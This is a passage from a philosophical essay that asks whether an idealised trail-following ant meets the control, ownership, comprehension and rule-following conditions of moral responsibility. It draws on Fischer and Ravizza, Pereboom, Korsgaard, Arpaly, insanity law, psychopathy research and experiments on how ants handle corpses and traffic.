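Borchert and Dewey think that many animals meet a reasons-responsive standard, including its moral part. On their view, an animal can deserve praise if it tracks the pain of others and that pain explains what it does. They argue that any stricter standard meant to exclude animals will also exclude many people. The idealised ant still fails their standard, because the only fact about other ants that affects its steering is where they have walked.

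### Making the mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism belong to the agent. A review of Fischer's essay collection *My Way* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that they added this requirement to handle cases where people acquire a mechanism in a way that undermines responsibility. If someone secretly rewired a woman's brain overnight, she might respond to reasons perfectly well in the morning, but it would seem wrong to hold her responsible for what the new wiring made her do.

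Agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must see that their choices have effects in the world, and see themselves as fair targets for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. They must also base these beliefs on their evidence.

Presumably no ant sees itself as a fair target for resentment, so no ant meets the ownership requirement. But this requirement involves much more than control. A being that sees itself this way must have some idea of what it is to wrong someone, so the requirement seems to include part of the comprehension condition.

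Borchert and Dewey make four objections to a demanding account of ownership, on which a mechanism is a person's own only if they have reflected on it and approved of it. First, people can't observe their own mechanisms well enough to do this. Second, it is odd to say that a mechanism isn't mine until I have reflected on it, since infants reason by induction and that reasoning is surely theirs. Third, very few people have ever done the reflecting. Fourth, the account implies that Huck Finn is not responsible for helping Jim, because he disapproves of the part of himself that made him do it.

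These are good objections to that account, but Fischer and Ravizza's own account doesn't require people to approve of their mechanisms. Huck knows that what he does affects Jim and thinks he deserves blame for it, so he seems to meet their requirement fairly easily. Infants are more of a problem for them, because an infant doesn't see itself as a target for resentment, yet its reasoning is still its own. They could reply that an infant's reasoning is its own in one sense, but not in the sense responsibility requires. That may be right, but then calling the mechanism "the agent's own" explains less than it appeared to.

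### Evolution, training and manipulation

One might argue that the ant isn't in control because evolution built its steering rule. People make similar arguments about trained dogs and designed machines. Pereboom's manipulation argument is the best-known attempt to show that a being's origins can undermine responsibility, although his argument is about people.

In each of Pereboom's four cases, Professor Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. In Case 1, neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly while he deliberates. In Case 2, they programmed him at the start of his life. In Case 3, his community trained him to be selfish. In Case 4, he grew up normally in a deterministic world. In every case, Plum wants to kill, endorses that desire and can respond to reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 and that none of the changes from one case to the next makes him responsible.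 If so, he isn't responsible in Case 4 either.

Some compatibilists, such as Michael McKenna, reply that if Plum meets all the conditions for responsibility, he is responsible even in Case 1. Fischer's reply, which Pereboom describes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, is less drastic. Fischer says that the mechanism isn't Plum's own in Case 1, but that Plum can still be responsible in Case 2, where the interference happens only at the beginning of his life. Pereboom admits that his criticism had neglected the ownership requirement.

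Fischer is probably right about Case 1, in which Plum resembles the spider whose legs the boy is pulling. Case 2 is less clear, because it is hard to see why Plum would be responsible if he was programmed at birth but not if he was programmed at noon. Perhaps the difference is that he has had years to find out what he is like and to change. If so, his responsibility depends on what he can do about his character, however he got it.

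The ant's situation is like Case 2, except that evolution, unlike a programmer, has no intentions. But evolution also shaped human beings, including the love that makes a parent run into a burning house. If the parent deserves credit for acting on that love, then a motive can have an evolutionary origin and still be one's own, and we can't hold the ant's evolutionary origin against it. Being manufactured doesn't rule out agency either, since Himma allows that a sufficiently sophisticated computer could be an agent if it met the criteria.

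Calling trail-following an instinct adds little. Borchert and Dewey quote the biologist Niko Tinbergen's definition of instinctive behaviour as highly stereotyped movements that depend on inherited machinery. Turning towards the stronger scent fits that definition reasonably well, but "stereotyped" describes how little the behaviour varies with circumstances, which the reasons test already measures.

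What an animal can learn later is better evidence of its control than where its mechanism came from. Garden ants can learn to ignore a trail but apparently not to avoid one. People can sometimes go further and reject values that their parents taught them. The difference seems to be one of degree. This fits Simoneau-Gilbert's proposal in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (2025) that moral agency is gradual and involves both self-control and knowledge. On that view, a garden ant could have a little self-control without being answerable for anything.

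### Standing back from one's motives

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard sets the highest standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she ties morality to "normative self-government". A self-governing being is aware of its reasons as reasons and can ask whether it ought to act on a motive. An angry man can ask whether his anger is justified, but an ant that smells a trail can't ask whether the scent is a good reason to turn left. Some animals, such as monkeys and dolphins, seem to monitor their own uncertainty, but this is different from asking what they ought to do.

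Writing for IAI, Mark Rowlands calls this kind of view "intellectualist" and finds a version of it in Aristotle too. As he reconstructs the argument behind it, a being that can't scrutinise its motives can't control them. If it can't control them, it makes no sense to say that it should resist them, and so its motives can't give it moral reasons to act.

Rowlands attacks the first link. He argues that a second layer of thought doesn't explain control, because the same question arises about that layer. Suppose the angry man reflects and decides to calm down. If he needs to scrutinise that decision to control it, he will have to scrutinise the scrutiny as well, and so on without end. If he can control the decision without scrutinising it, it is unclear why he couldn't have controlled his anger in the same way.

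We can test this by giving the idealised ant a second rule that monitors the first. If the ant has followed a trail for ten minutes without reaching food or the nest, it ignores the scent. This ant could escape from a circular mill, so in an ordinary sense it has more control than before. But it follows the second rule as automatically as the first, and it would be strange to start blaming it for its mistakes. Rowlands is therefore right that a second layer of monitoring doesn't by itself produce the control that responsibility requires, though it can make a being better at avoiding errors.

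Korsgaard can reasonably reply that the monitoring rule is the wrong kind of second layer, because it checks how much time has passed, whereas a person who stands back asks whether a motive is a good reason to act. The person can then respond to considerations that neither of the ant's rules can take into account, such as the anger being unfair to someone. Reflection doesn't require an endless series of further checks, as long as it is itself responsive to reasons. But then responsiveness to reasons explains the control, and reflection is valuable because it lets a person respond to more reasons.

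Korsgaard's standard might also seem to exclude too many people. We admire someone who sees a drowning child and jumps in without a thought, although the rescuer has not stood back from anything. Korsgaard can answer that the rescuer was able to stand back but had no need to. This answer covers most adults but not young children. Few philosophers hold young children fully answerable anyway, so excluding them is a problem mainly for the further claim that they can't act for moral reasons.

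That further claim is the one Rowlands most wants to reject. He thinks that some animals act for moral reasons but agrees that they aren't responsible for what they do. If his objection succeeds, he can't explain their lack of responsibility by saying that they can't scrutinise, and so can't control, their motives. Borchert and Dewey complain that he relies partly on Kantian assumptions when he denies that animals are moral agents. A more promising explanation he could give is that animals aren't responsible because they don't understand what they are doing in moral terms, but this would rest on the comprehension condition alone.

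## Comprehension: what recognising a moral consideration takes

The comprehension condition requires a moral agent to recognise what matters morally in its situation. A toddler who stops pulling the cat's tail when her father frowns knows something about right and wrong, and so does a judge who can explain why one killing is murder and another is self-defence. Whether a child, a dog or an ant meets the condition depends on how much understanding recognition requires.

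### Himma's four abilities

Himma divides the knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities, and someone can have some of them without the others.

A moral agent needs moral concepts such as "wrong", "obligatory" and "permissible". A two-year-old may say "naughty" about whatever gets her told off, but she has the concept of wrong only when she can think that something might be wrong even if nobody would ever scold her for it.

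It also has to grasp basic principles, such as Himma's example that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth* (2002), imagines an extremist called Ron who believes that killing people is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. Ron would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, and only his wish to do right stops him. He has the concept of wrong and cares about it, but he doesn't grasp Himma's principle.

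The third ability is seeing which facts make a rule relevant. The rule against harming people applies to someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head and pulls the trigger. It applies because the gun is loaded, and the gun's colour is irrelevant. Finally, a moral agent must apply rules correctly in plain cases, and knowing that a rule is relevant doesn't guarantee this. A boy who takes eleven of the twelve biscuits may see that the rule about sharing applies but wrongly decide that leaving one counts as sharing.

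Most people have gaps in their moral understanding. Arpaly describes a mother who runs her adult son's life and can't understand what "paternalism" means, however often people explain it to her. She lacks that concept, but she could still be held responsible for theft or cruelty. Himma allows for such gaps by requiring only a "minimally adequate" understanding of moral concepts and a grasp of the most basic principles.

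All four abilities involve concepts or rules. An animal that helped a companion because the companion was suffering, without any idea that helping was right, would have none of them. Some philosophers think such an animal would still recognise something morally important.

### Five readings of "recognise"

Suppose a baby is crying in the next room. Recognising what matters here could mean at least five things, each apparently more demanding than the last.

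| Reading | What it takes | In the case of the baby |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Responding to a proxy | Going towards the sound of crying, even if it comes from a television |
| Feature | Detecting the morally relevant feature itself | Registering that the baby is in distress, whatever the signs are |
| Concern | Being moved by that feature as what matters | Going because the baby is in distress, and not just to stop the noise |
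| Judgement | Judging that the feature matters | Thinking that the distress is bad, or that someone ought to help |
| Understanding | Explaining why, and extending the judgement to new cases | Seeing that a silent, feverish baby needs help for a similar reason |

The abilities Himma requires are mostly abilities to make judgements. Rowlands thinks concern is enough for acting on a moral reason. Simoneau-Gilbert also defends a weaker reading of the comprehension condition than Himma's. She argues that emotional contagion, which is catching another's feelings, gives animals and young children access to the badness of others' suffering. In her account, the empathetic animal suffers in tune with another individual, and its feeling is about that individual. This matters because an animal that merely felt unwell near a suffering companion would have access only to its own discomfort.

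The philosopher Alison Hills has described moral understanding in detail. Suppose a girl's aunt tells her that it is wrong to read her sister's diary because it invades her sister's privacy. If the girl trusts her aunt, she may now know why it is wrong. On Hills's view, understanding why takes the ability to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain this in her own words;
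3. conclude that it is wrong from the fact that it invades her sister's privacy;
4. draw a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as reading her sister's messages;
5. give the right explanation when she knows only that reading the diary is wrong;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case.

A girl who had only her aunt's word to go on might leave the diary alone and pick up the phone.

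Paulina Sliwa thinks Hills's account is too narrow. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain what people learn from their own experience. For example, a man who has lost a parent may see at once that a joke will hurt a bereaved friend, without being any better than other people at explaining why. If Sliwa is right, being unable to explain a moral judgement is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand it, which matters a lot for young children.

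### Acting for a moral reason without knowing it

A grocer who charges fair prices only because honesty is good for business does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. Arpaly, who takes the example from Kant, explains that the grocer's reasons have nothing to do with what makes fair pricing right. In her view, people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right.

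People can respond to moral reasons in two ways. Suppose Clara visits her neighbour because he is lonely. She is responding to a moral reason *de re* (Latin for "about the thing"), because she acts on the fact that makes the visit right, whether or not she thinks of it in moral terms. If she visits him because it is the right thing to do, she is responding *de dicto* ("about what is said"), because she thinks of her reason in moral terms.

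Most people care about morality both de dicto and de re. Arpaly's *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* separates the two with a thought experiment. A clever book persuades two women that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana, who cares about morality de dicto, starts doing it, while Deirdre, who cares about it de re, still refuses, even if that means being immoral.

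Arpaly thinks Huckleberry Finn is like Deirdre. As Huck and Jim travel on the raft, Huck keeps noticing how alike they are, down to their superstitions. He never thinks this over, but he begins to treat Jim as a friend, and to his own surprise he apologises to him. On her reading, Huck can't turn Jim in largely because he has come to see him as a person. He therefore acts for a moral reason, while believing he is doing wrong.

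Huck deserves credit only if those were his motives. Jonathan Bennett, who introduced the example to philosophers, thinks Huck is just soft-hearted. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if his reluctance were like the human weakness for animals with big eyes. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, also questions whether philosophers have found the right motives in the book. The last part of the novel is hard to reconcile with Arpaly's reading, because Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's needlessly elaborate rescue while Jim remains locked up. But her argument requires only that someone could act from the motives she describes, whatever Twain had in mind.

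*Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007), a commentary on Arpaly's book, raises the more serious objection that she confuses responding to moral reasons unknowingly with having an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles. Huck believes that people should be loyal to their friends, and perhaps he acts on that principle without being sure how much weight it deserves. If so, his case offers less support to the idea that a being with no principles at all could deserve praise.

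Some philosophers think that both kinds of concern earn moral credit. Arpaly's later paper is an argument that they can't both do so:

1. If a motive earns credit for right acts, nobody is to blame for acting purely from that motive.
2. Some people do wrong purely because they want to do right and have made an honest mistake about what is right.
3. So if wanting to do right earns credit, an honest moral mistake excuses a person from blame.
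4. If believing that a wrong act is right removes the blame, believing that a right act is wrong removes the credit.
5. So if wanting to do right earns credit, Huck gets none.

She supports step 4 by comparing moral mistakes with factual ones. Eve isn't to blame if she gives Sasha poison because she honestly believes it is vitamins, and she deserves no credit if she gives him vitamins that she believes are poison.

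The comparison between Eve and Huck is not quite convincing. Eve's mistake about the vitamins means that she can't be giving them to Sasha because they will do him good. Huck is still acting for a good reason despite his mistake, since he sees Jim as a person. Someone could therefore accept that honest moral mistakes excuse people and still give Huck credit.

Even without the fourth step, the first three show that anyone who agrees with Aristotle that ignorance of what one ought to do is no excuse must conclude that wanting to do right doesn't earn credit by itself. If instead only de dicto concern (wanting to do what is right as such) earns credit, an animal without the concept of right can never deserve any, however kind it is.

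### Separating a signal from what it signals

We can test whether a being responds to a fact or only to a signal of it by presenting the signal without the fact, then the fact without the signal, and seeing which one the being's behaviour follows. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by rewording a moral question without changing what it is about.

In *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants* (1958), Wilson, Durlach and Roth did both halves of this test, although they were interested in chemistry. They studied the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex badius*, which carries dead nestmates to a refuse pile. They used acetone to extract chemicals from decomposing corpses, daubed the extract on various objects, and watched what the ants did. They also soaked three corpses in acetone for one to three weeks to remove the chemicals.

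| Object | What the ants did |
|---|---|
| Ordinary corpse | Carried it to the refuse pile |
| Corpse after soaking | Licked and chewed it, and took one into the nest |
| Soaked corpse with extract added | Carried it to the refuse pile |
| Paper with extract | Carried it to the refuse pile |
| Plain paper | Mostly left it alone for hours |
| Live ant with extract | Carried it to the refuse pile |

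The live ants were walking about when their nestmates picked them up. They folded their legs and let themselves be carried, then got up and went back to the nest. This happened repeatedly for an hour or two. Paper treated with extract from dead mealworms had the same effect as paper treated with extract from dead ants. In these experiments, the ants' behaviour depended on the chemicals, not on whether an ant was dead.

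Later work complicates this result. *Dependence of Necrophoric Response to Oleic Acid on Social Context* (Gordon, 1983) tested oleic acid, a fatty acid that builds up in corpses and the only pure chemical to produce the response in the 1958 study. Gordon left pieces of paper treated with the acid near the nests of four colonies. Over 22 one-hour trials, the ants took 45% of the papers to the refuse pile and 49% into the nest, as if they were food. The papers usually went to the pile when many ants were working on it or repairing the nest, and into the nest when many were feeding or gathering in groups. Gordon thinks an ant generally takes the paper wherever its current job would take it, though this doesn't explain the ants that were only gathering.

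Gordon also had little success repeating the live-ant result. She chilled 15 workers and put a drop of oleic acid on each, but nestmates carried only two of them to the refuse pile. They carried none of the nine she treated without chilling. Her experiment differed from that of Wilson and colleagues, who had used corpse extract on their live ants, not pure oleic acid.

Choe, Millar and Rust (2009), in *Chemical signals associated with life inhibit necrophoresis in Argentine ants*, found a possible explanation for why these ants remove dead nestmates but not live ones. The chemicals that trigger removal are present even on living ants, but two other chemicals, dolichodial and iridomyrmecin, stop nestmates from responding to them. These two chemicals disappear from an ant's surface within about an hour of its death.

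Workers of this species normally carry stray pupae back into the nest, so Choe and colleagues coated live pupae with extracts from dead ants. When the extract came from ants that had been dead for an hour, workers took 18 of 20 live pupae to the refuse pile. When it came from freshly killed ants, which still had the signs of life, workers took only two there and left the rest where they were. When the pupae were coated only with solvent, workers carried all 20 into the nest.

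Choe and colleagues suggest that similar signs of life protected Gordon's ants. This is plausible, but it is unclear why those signs didn't protect the live ants in 1958. Species may also differ. *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* (2018) describes fatty acids as death cues shared by many arthropods, and chemicals like the Argentine ant's as probably specific to particular groups. According to *Social organization of necrophoresis* (2024), oleic and linoleic acid take about 24 hours to build up on a dead worker and trigger its removal.

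The 18 pupae that the ants discarded were alive. An ant that checks for signs of life as well as signs of death will make fewer mistakes, but it is still responding to signals.

People depend on signals too. A doctor who can't find a pulse may think that a patient is dead, but she changes her mind if the patient blinks, because she wants to know whether the patient is alive and a blink is evidence of that. Being fooled once therefore doesn't show that a being responds only to a signal. A better test is whether other evidence about the fact can correct the mistake. The ants in 1958 didn't treat a nestmate's walking as evidence of anything, and the repeated carrying suggests that such evidence couldn't correct their mistake, although Wilson and colleagues don't report whether the same workers did the carrying each time.

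What counts as a proxy also depends on which fact we mean. If corpses matter to a colony because they spread disease, even an ant that could reliably tell the dead from the living would be responding to a proxy for infection.

The idealised trail-following ant fails the test because it follows a scent even when the trail leads to no food, as in a circular mill, and would walk past food that no trail led to. Even food is only a proxy for what would matter morally, which is other ants' need to eat. We can therefore deny that this ant comprehends anything moral without deciding which of the more demanding readings is correct.

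Passing the test wouldn't establish concern. A father may know that his baby is in distress and go to her only because he wants quiet. We could check his motive by offering him earplugs and seeing whether he still goes to her.

### Knowing without caring

None of the abilities Himma describes requires a person to care about right and wrong. Criminal law takes a similar approach to insanity. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot and killed the British prime minister's secretary, and a jury acquitted him on the ground of insanity. After a public outcry, English judges ruled that the defence must show that a disease of the mind prevented the accused from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. An accused who knew that his act was wrong but did not care would not meet this test.

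The two halves of this test resemble the difference between Aristotle's ignorance of particulars and Himma's ignorance of right and wrong. In 2020 the US Supreme Court allowed Kansas to keep a law that excuses only people whose illness prevents them from forming the intention the crime requires. Justice Breyer, who dissented, compared a defendant who kills a man because he thinks the man is a dog with one who kills a man because he thinks a dog has ordered him to. Kansas would acquit the first and convict the second, although both are severely deluded. On Himma's view the second man's conviction looks like a mistake, since his delusion may have kept him from seeing that the killing was wrong.

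Courts also disagree about what "wrong" means. In England it means "against the law", following the 1952 case of Windle, who gave his wife a fatal dose of aspirin and told the police he supposed they would hang him. But knowing that an act is illegal is not the same as knowing that it is wrong, because a person could learn which acts lead to prison without grasping what is bad about any of them.

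Some philosophers think psychopaths are in roughly this position. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and remorse, and persistent antisocial behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people generally regard psychopaths as responsible to some extent, despite their impairments.

Arpaly distinguishes two ways of failing to respond to moral reasons. The mother who can't grasp paternalism doesn't perceive the moral problem. Mary, in another example, knows that she will break a promise and upset a friend if she doesn't return a book, but she stays at home because it is freezing outside. She perceives everything relevant but doesn't care enough. If psychopaths are like Mary, only much worse, they meet the comprehension condition.

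Psychologists have tested this with a distinction that most children draw by about age four. Children say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with permission. In 1995 James Blair found that psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals mostly failed to distinguish the two kinds of act. Unexpectedly, they said that even the minor offences would be wrong with permission, and Blair suspected that this was because they wanted to look reformed.

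Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive in a 2012 study of American prisoners. They told the prisoners how many of the listed acts were moral violations, so condemning everything would no longer make them look good. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, though some individual traits, including emotional deficits, were linked to poorer answers. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found only a small relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

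This evidence makes it hard to claim that psychopaths in general don't know right from wrong. But it doesn't show that they understand why wrong acts are wrong, because a prisoner could sort the acts correctly by remembering what other people condemn. Neil Levy argues that psychopaths lack the moral knowledge that full responsibility requires. Matthew Talbert replies that a psychopath's acts can express contempt for a victim, and so deserve blame, even if he can't see why the victim's interests should count.

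If a psychopath really can judge that an act is wrong, his indifference is better described as a failure of control than of comprehension. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he would be receptive to moral reasons but not reactive to them. But his indifference doesn't show that he couldn't react to them, just as Mary's staying indoors doesn't show that she couldn't have gone out.

The psychopath also shows that the five readings don't form a strict order. He may judge that suffering matters without being moved by it, while an animal might be moved by suffering without judging anything, so neither simply has more of the same ability.

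### How high to set the standard

If recognising a moral consideration required reflecting on one's own motives and principles, many people would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Korsgaard's standard of self-government is arguably out of reach for many ordinary adults as well as young children. The same entry suggests that philosophers may be confusing what it takes to justify a moral belief with what it takes to have one. People may need to reflect to justify the belief that murder is bad, but they can have the belief without being able to justify it.

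Nelson, in *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, criticises Korsgaard's reason for excluding animals from morality. Korsgaard holds that an animal can't assess its own attitudes because they are like a lens through which it sees the world. As Nelson reconstructs her argument, a being can be moral if and only if it has rationality, and animals can't be moral because they lack it. He objects that the argument uses "rationality" in two senses. In the claim about what morality requires, it includes a kind of freedom that, for Kant, no observation can establish in anyone, while in the claim about animals it is a psychological capacity that scientists can study. He concludes that Kantians should treat animal morality as an open question.

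Korsgaard could repair the argument by using the psychological sense throughout. She would then have to explain why a being needs this particular capacity to be moral, and she would again face the problem that some ordinary adults seem to lack it.

Weak readings have the opposite problem of including too much. By the low standard that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller set for detection, a hospital heart monitor detects that a patient needs help. Requiring concern excludes the monitor, but it may still include rats, and perhaps one-year-olds who become upset when another baby cries, even though few people would blame a one-year-old for anything.

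Part of this disagreement disappears once we separate acting for a moral reason from being answerable. Concern may well be enough for acting on a moral reason, but being answerable seems to require more, because a person who answers for an act must be able to follow the complaint against them. When an adult says "You hurt her", the child has to take this as a reason why she shouldn't have done it, not just as a sign that she is in trouble. She must be able to judge plain cases and follow an explanation, but she doesn't need to give one.

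She doesn't need the right moral beliefs either. Arpaly points out that Kant thought it wrong to sell one's hair and believed wives should obey their husbands, yet nobody denies that he was thinking about morality. This is a problem for Himma's second ability if grasping a principle means accepting it. Ron rejects the principle that it is wrong to kill people, but we would certainly blame him if he killed a stranger. It would be better to say that Ron grasps the principle because he can understand it, although he doesn't believe it.

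By this standard, babies aren't answerable for their actions, but some quite young children are answerable for some of theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts on which children are responsible in some social situations and not in others. A six-year-old can understand a complaint about hitting her brother but may not understand one about betraying a confidence.

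## Why being guided by a signal is not yet following a rule

An ant on a trail behaves as if obeying an instruction to turn towards the stronger scent. Duties are rules that a being can obey or break, so an ant that really obeyed an instruction would have part of what a moral agent needs. The philosopher Martin Kusch denies that ants follow rules, while Lorini and colleagues think they might. To judge between them, we need to know what following a rule involves beyond reacting consistently to a signal.

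### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the distinction, a rule that guides someone also explains what they do. Planets move in accordance with the laws of planetary motion without being guided by them, whereas a driver who stops at a red light on an empty road does so because of the rule.

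We can't always tell from someone's behaviour which rule they are following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the example of a person who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If she is adding two, then 12 is the correct next number and 13 is a mistake. But what she has written also fits the rule "add two until you reach ten, then add three", which would make 13 correct. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, point out that infinitely many rules are consistent with the same behaviour.

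The ant falls somewhere between the planet and the driver. Scent guides it, since it would have turned right if the scent had been stronger on the right. The driver also responds to a signal, but for her, driving through the red light would break a rule. It is much less clear that anything the ant could do would be a mistake from its own point of view.

### Kusch on odour marks

Kusch used ants as an example in 2006, in a passage that Lorini and colleagues quote. He grants that odour marks may guide an ant, but he denies that this makes it a rule-follower. His argument goes roughly like this:

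1. We can regard a being as a rule-follower only if we can think of it as having the concepts "correct" and "incorrect", or something like them.
2. People acquire these concepts through teaching and training, and by justifying what they do to each other.
3. We have no idea how ants could acquire them.
4. So we would not regard ants as rule-followers.

The third step is weak evidence that ants lack a concept, because they might acquire it in a way we don't know about. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says they have it.

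Kusch's first step is plausible if having the concept of "incorrect" requires only being able to understand that one has done something wrong when told so. Requiring more may seem too demanding because, as Andrews and colleagues note, people follow many norms that nobody ever states, such as how close to stand to a stranger. Someone can keep the right distance all her life without thinking about correctness. But if a friend told her she had stood too close to people at a party, she would understand that she had done something wrong.

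In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit describes a similar ability. Two people who classify something differently can recognise that at least one of them isn't operating properly. Two cooks who disagree about whether a tomato is ripe, for example, may taste it to find out who is right. When two ants take different branches at a fork, neither seems to treat the difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

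### Ant traffic rules

Lorini and colleagues borrow a distinction from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A prescriptive rule concerns what a being ought to do, and a being can break it. A descriptive rule is a researcher's summary of what animals typically do in some situation. An animal can't break a descriptive rule, although its behavior may show that the summary was inaccurate.

Biologists often describe ants in terms of rules, and traffic is a good example. On a narrow trail, leaf-cutting ants on their way out could easily block those coming home with leaves. Daniel Strömbom and Audrey Dussutour proposed three priority rules for one species, *Atta colombica*:

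- An ant without a load doesn't try to pass a loaded ant ahead of it.
- An outbound ant stops for a loaded ant, and sometimes also for the unloaded ants behind it.
- An unloaded ant stops for an outbound one, unless the outbound ant is already waiting because it met a loaded ant.

The rules apply only where there is a risk of congestion. Researchers saw groups of inbound and outbound ants take turns on narrow paths, but on wider paths the order was no different from random.

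Strömbom and Dussutour wrote these rules, which sound like the highway code, for a model that treats ants as self-propelled particles. A particle in a model has no sense of what it ought to do, so even an exact match between the model and real ant traffic wouldn't show that ants have such a sense.

The wording of a rule can also mislead. The biologist Deborah Gordon phrased one in the first person, roughly "I'm a forager, and if I keep meeting returning patrollers, I remain likely to go out". Her evidence is that a forager becomes less likely to go out when it meets no returning patroller, which is good evidence for a descriptive rule. But the rule can't be prescriptive as it stands, because nobody could break a rule about what they are likely to do.

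A driver who ignores a give-way sign on a single-lane bridge has broken a rule, and the drivers coming the other way will probably sound their horns. If an ant pushes past a loaded nestmate, we know only that the descriptive rule, that ants give way to loaded nestmates, has an exception. The case for a prescriptive rule would be stronger if other ants reacted to the pushing as an offence, which is why the policing of egg-laying in insect colonies is a more promising example than ant traffic.

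### Three answers about ants and norms

Lorini and colleagues defend the idea that ants follow norms as a plausible working hypothesis, but don't claim to have shown it. They set out three possible answers.

| Answer | What would guide the ant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No norms | Signals, without any "ought" | Kusch's ant following odour marks |
| Full norms | A prescriptive rule with the structure of a sentence | "If you find a small hole in the ground, enlarge it" |
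| Simpler norms | A template of how something ought to be, which isn't like a sentence | An ant repairing a damaged nest |

The third answer comes from de Waal, who thinks a spider mending its web has a template of how the web ought to look. An ant probably has no template of a whole nest, so Lorini and colleagues suggest that it compares its immediate surroundings with smaller models. They also mention Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra's proposal that an insect correcting its route compares its position with a mental map.

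The evidence for the second answer is thin, because the sentences come from the researchers. The third answer is more plausible, since animals do repair what they build. But we need evidence of what the template contains other than the repair itself. In one of Lorini and colleagues' examples, an ant that finds a small hole enlarges it, and in another, an ant that perceives a depression in the ground fills it. We could credit the first ant with a template of a larger hole and the second with a template of level ground. If we would credit an ant with a matching template whatever it did, the template doesn't explain the ant's behavior.

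Correcting a deviation is also very easy, since even a thermostat does it when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Andrews and Westra partly recognise this, because they also require feelings of wrongness when things don't match. Such feelings would distinguish an ant from a thermostat, but nest repair alone is no evidence that ants have them.

### Norms without rule-followers

Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (*In search of animal normativity*, 2024) recommend setting these psychological questions aside at first. Researchers disagree about what goes on in people's minds when they follow social norms, so there is no agreed standard for testing animals. Westra and colleagues compare this to a 1990s dispute over whether animals have culture, in which sceptics insisted that culture requires teaching and imitation. Research moved faster once biologists looked for lasting traditions first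 and asked what produced them later.

They propose looking for "normative regularities", which they define as socially maintained patterns of behavioural conformity within a community. Queuing at a bus stop is one, because people who push in get angry looks. Rewards can also maintain conformity, for example when an animal that conforms gains status or acceptance. If everyone drinks a lot of water on a hot day, that isn't a normative regularity, because they do it out of thirst.

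Mormon crickets seem to show that this definition is too broad. They march in swarms and eat swarm-mates that stop marching. The threat of cannibalism maintains this pattern of conformity, but it would be odd to say that crickets have a social norm in favour of marching.

Andrews and colleagues accept the result. They want a broad definition so that researchers don't exclude any mechanism in advance, and they sort the mechanisms afterwards. On their scale of rule-following, the crickets are at the lowest level, where a pattern arises from shared biology with very little mental representation. Higher levels involve simple learning, then mental maps or motor plans, then sentence-like representations of rules, and finally rules that people state and discuss in language.

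This is a reasonable way to organise research, but it means that we can find a norm in a community and still learn little about its members. A cricket that marches because the one behind will otherwise eat it need not think that it ought to march. So Kusch could accept everything Westra and colleagues say about crickets and still deny that any cricket follows a rule.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes faces a similar problem. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a commentary on her work, asks whether her view would count fruit flies as normative creatures. Female fruit flies that watch another female mate come to prefer males of the same colour as her mate, and the preference can spread until it becomes a local tradition. In her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes says that what she calls implicit normativity requires both compliance and enforcement.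 The flies' tradition apparently has no enforcement, so it wouldn't qualify. The crickets are harder for her to exclude, unless compliance has to be learned. Explicit normativity, on her view, requires language, which ants and crickets clearly lack.

Trail-following may not even be a normative regularity. An ant that wanders off the trail may miss the food, but there is no sign that nestmates punish ants for wandering or reward them for staying. Ants make the trail together, but they seem to stay on it because they respond to the scent.

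### Knowing what one is doing but not why

Setiya's ant, which may know what it is doing but not why, also fails to follow a rule. This failure has nothing to do with consciousness. Setiya points out that a writer napping between paragraphs still knows that he is writing an essay, and the ant could have the same sort of knowledge of its task.

The ant lacks knowledge of why it is doing the task, and Setiya sets a low standard for such knowledge. Many philosophers think that acting for a reason involves seeing the reason as at least a partial justification. Setiya requires only that people take the reason to explain what they are doing. A man may know that he is eating a third slice of cake because it is delicious, without thinking that this makes eating it a good idea.

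Following a rule seems to require at least knowing why you are doing what you do. The driver at the red light can say that she has stopped because the light is red, even if she has no idea why the town put a traffic light there. Setiya's ant doesn't know why it turns left, so it can't be turning left because a rule requires it.

Setiya's example is only a possibility, and Elizabeth Anscombe would have rejected it. She thought we would have no concept of intentional action if we couldn't ask people why they were doing things. If she is right, the ant doesn't act intentionally, which puts it even further from following a rule.

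### Going wrong by the standard of a function

Setiya says the ant's actions have a biological purpose but not an intentional one. This explains how an ant can go wrong even if it has no standard of its own. The function of trail-following is to get ants to food or back home, and in a circular mill their steering no longer serves that function.

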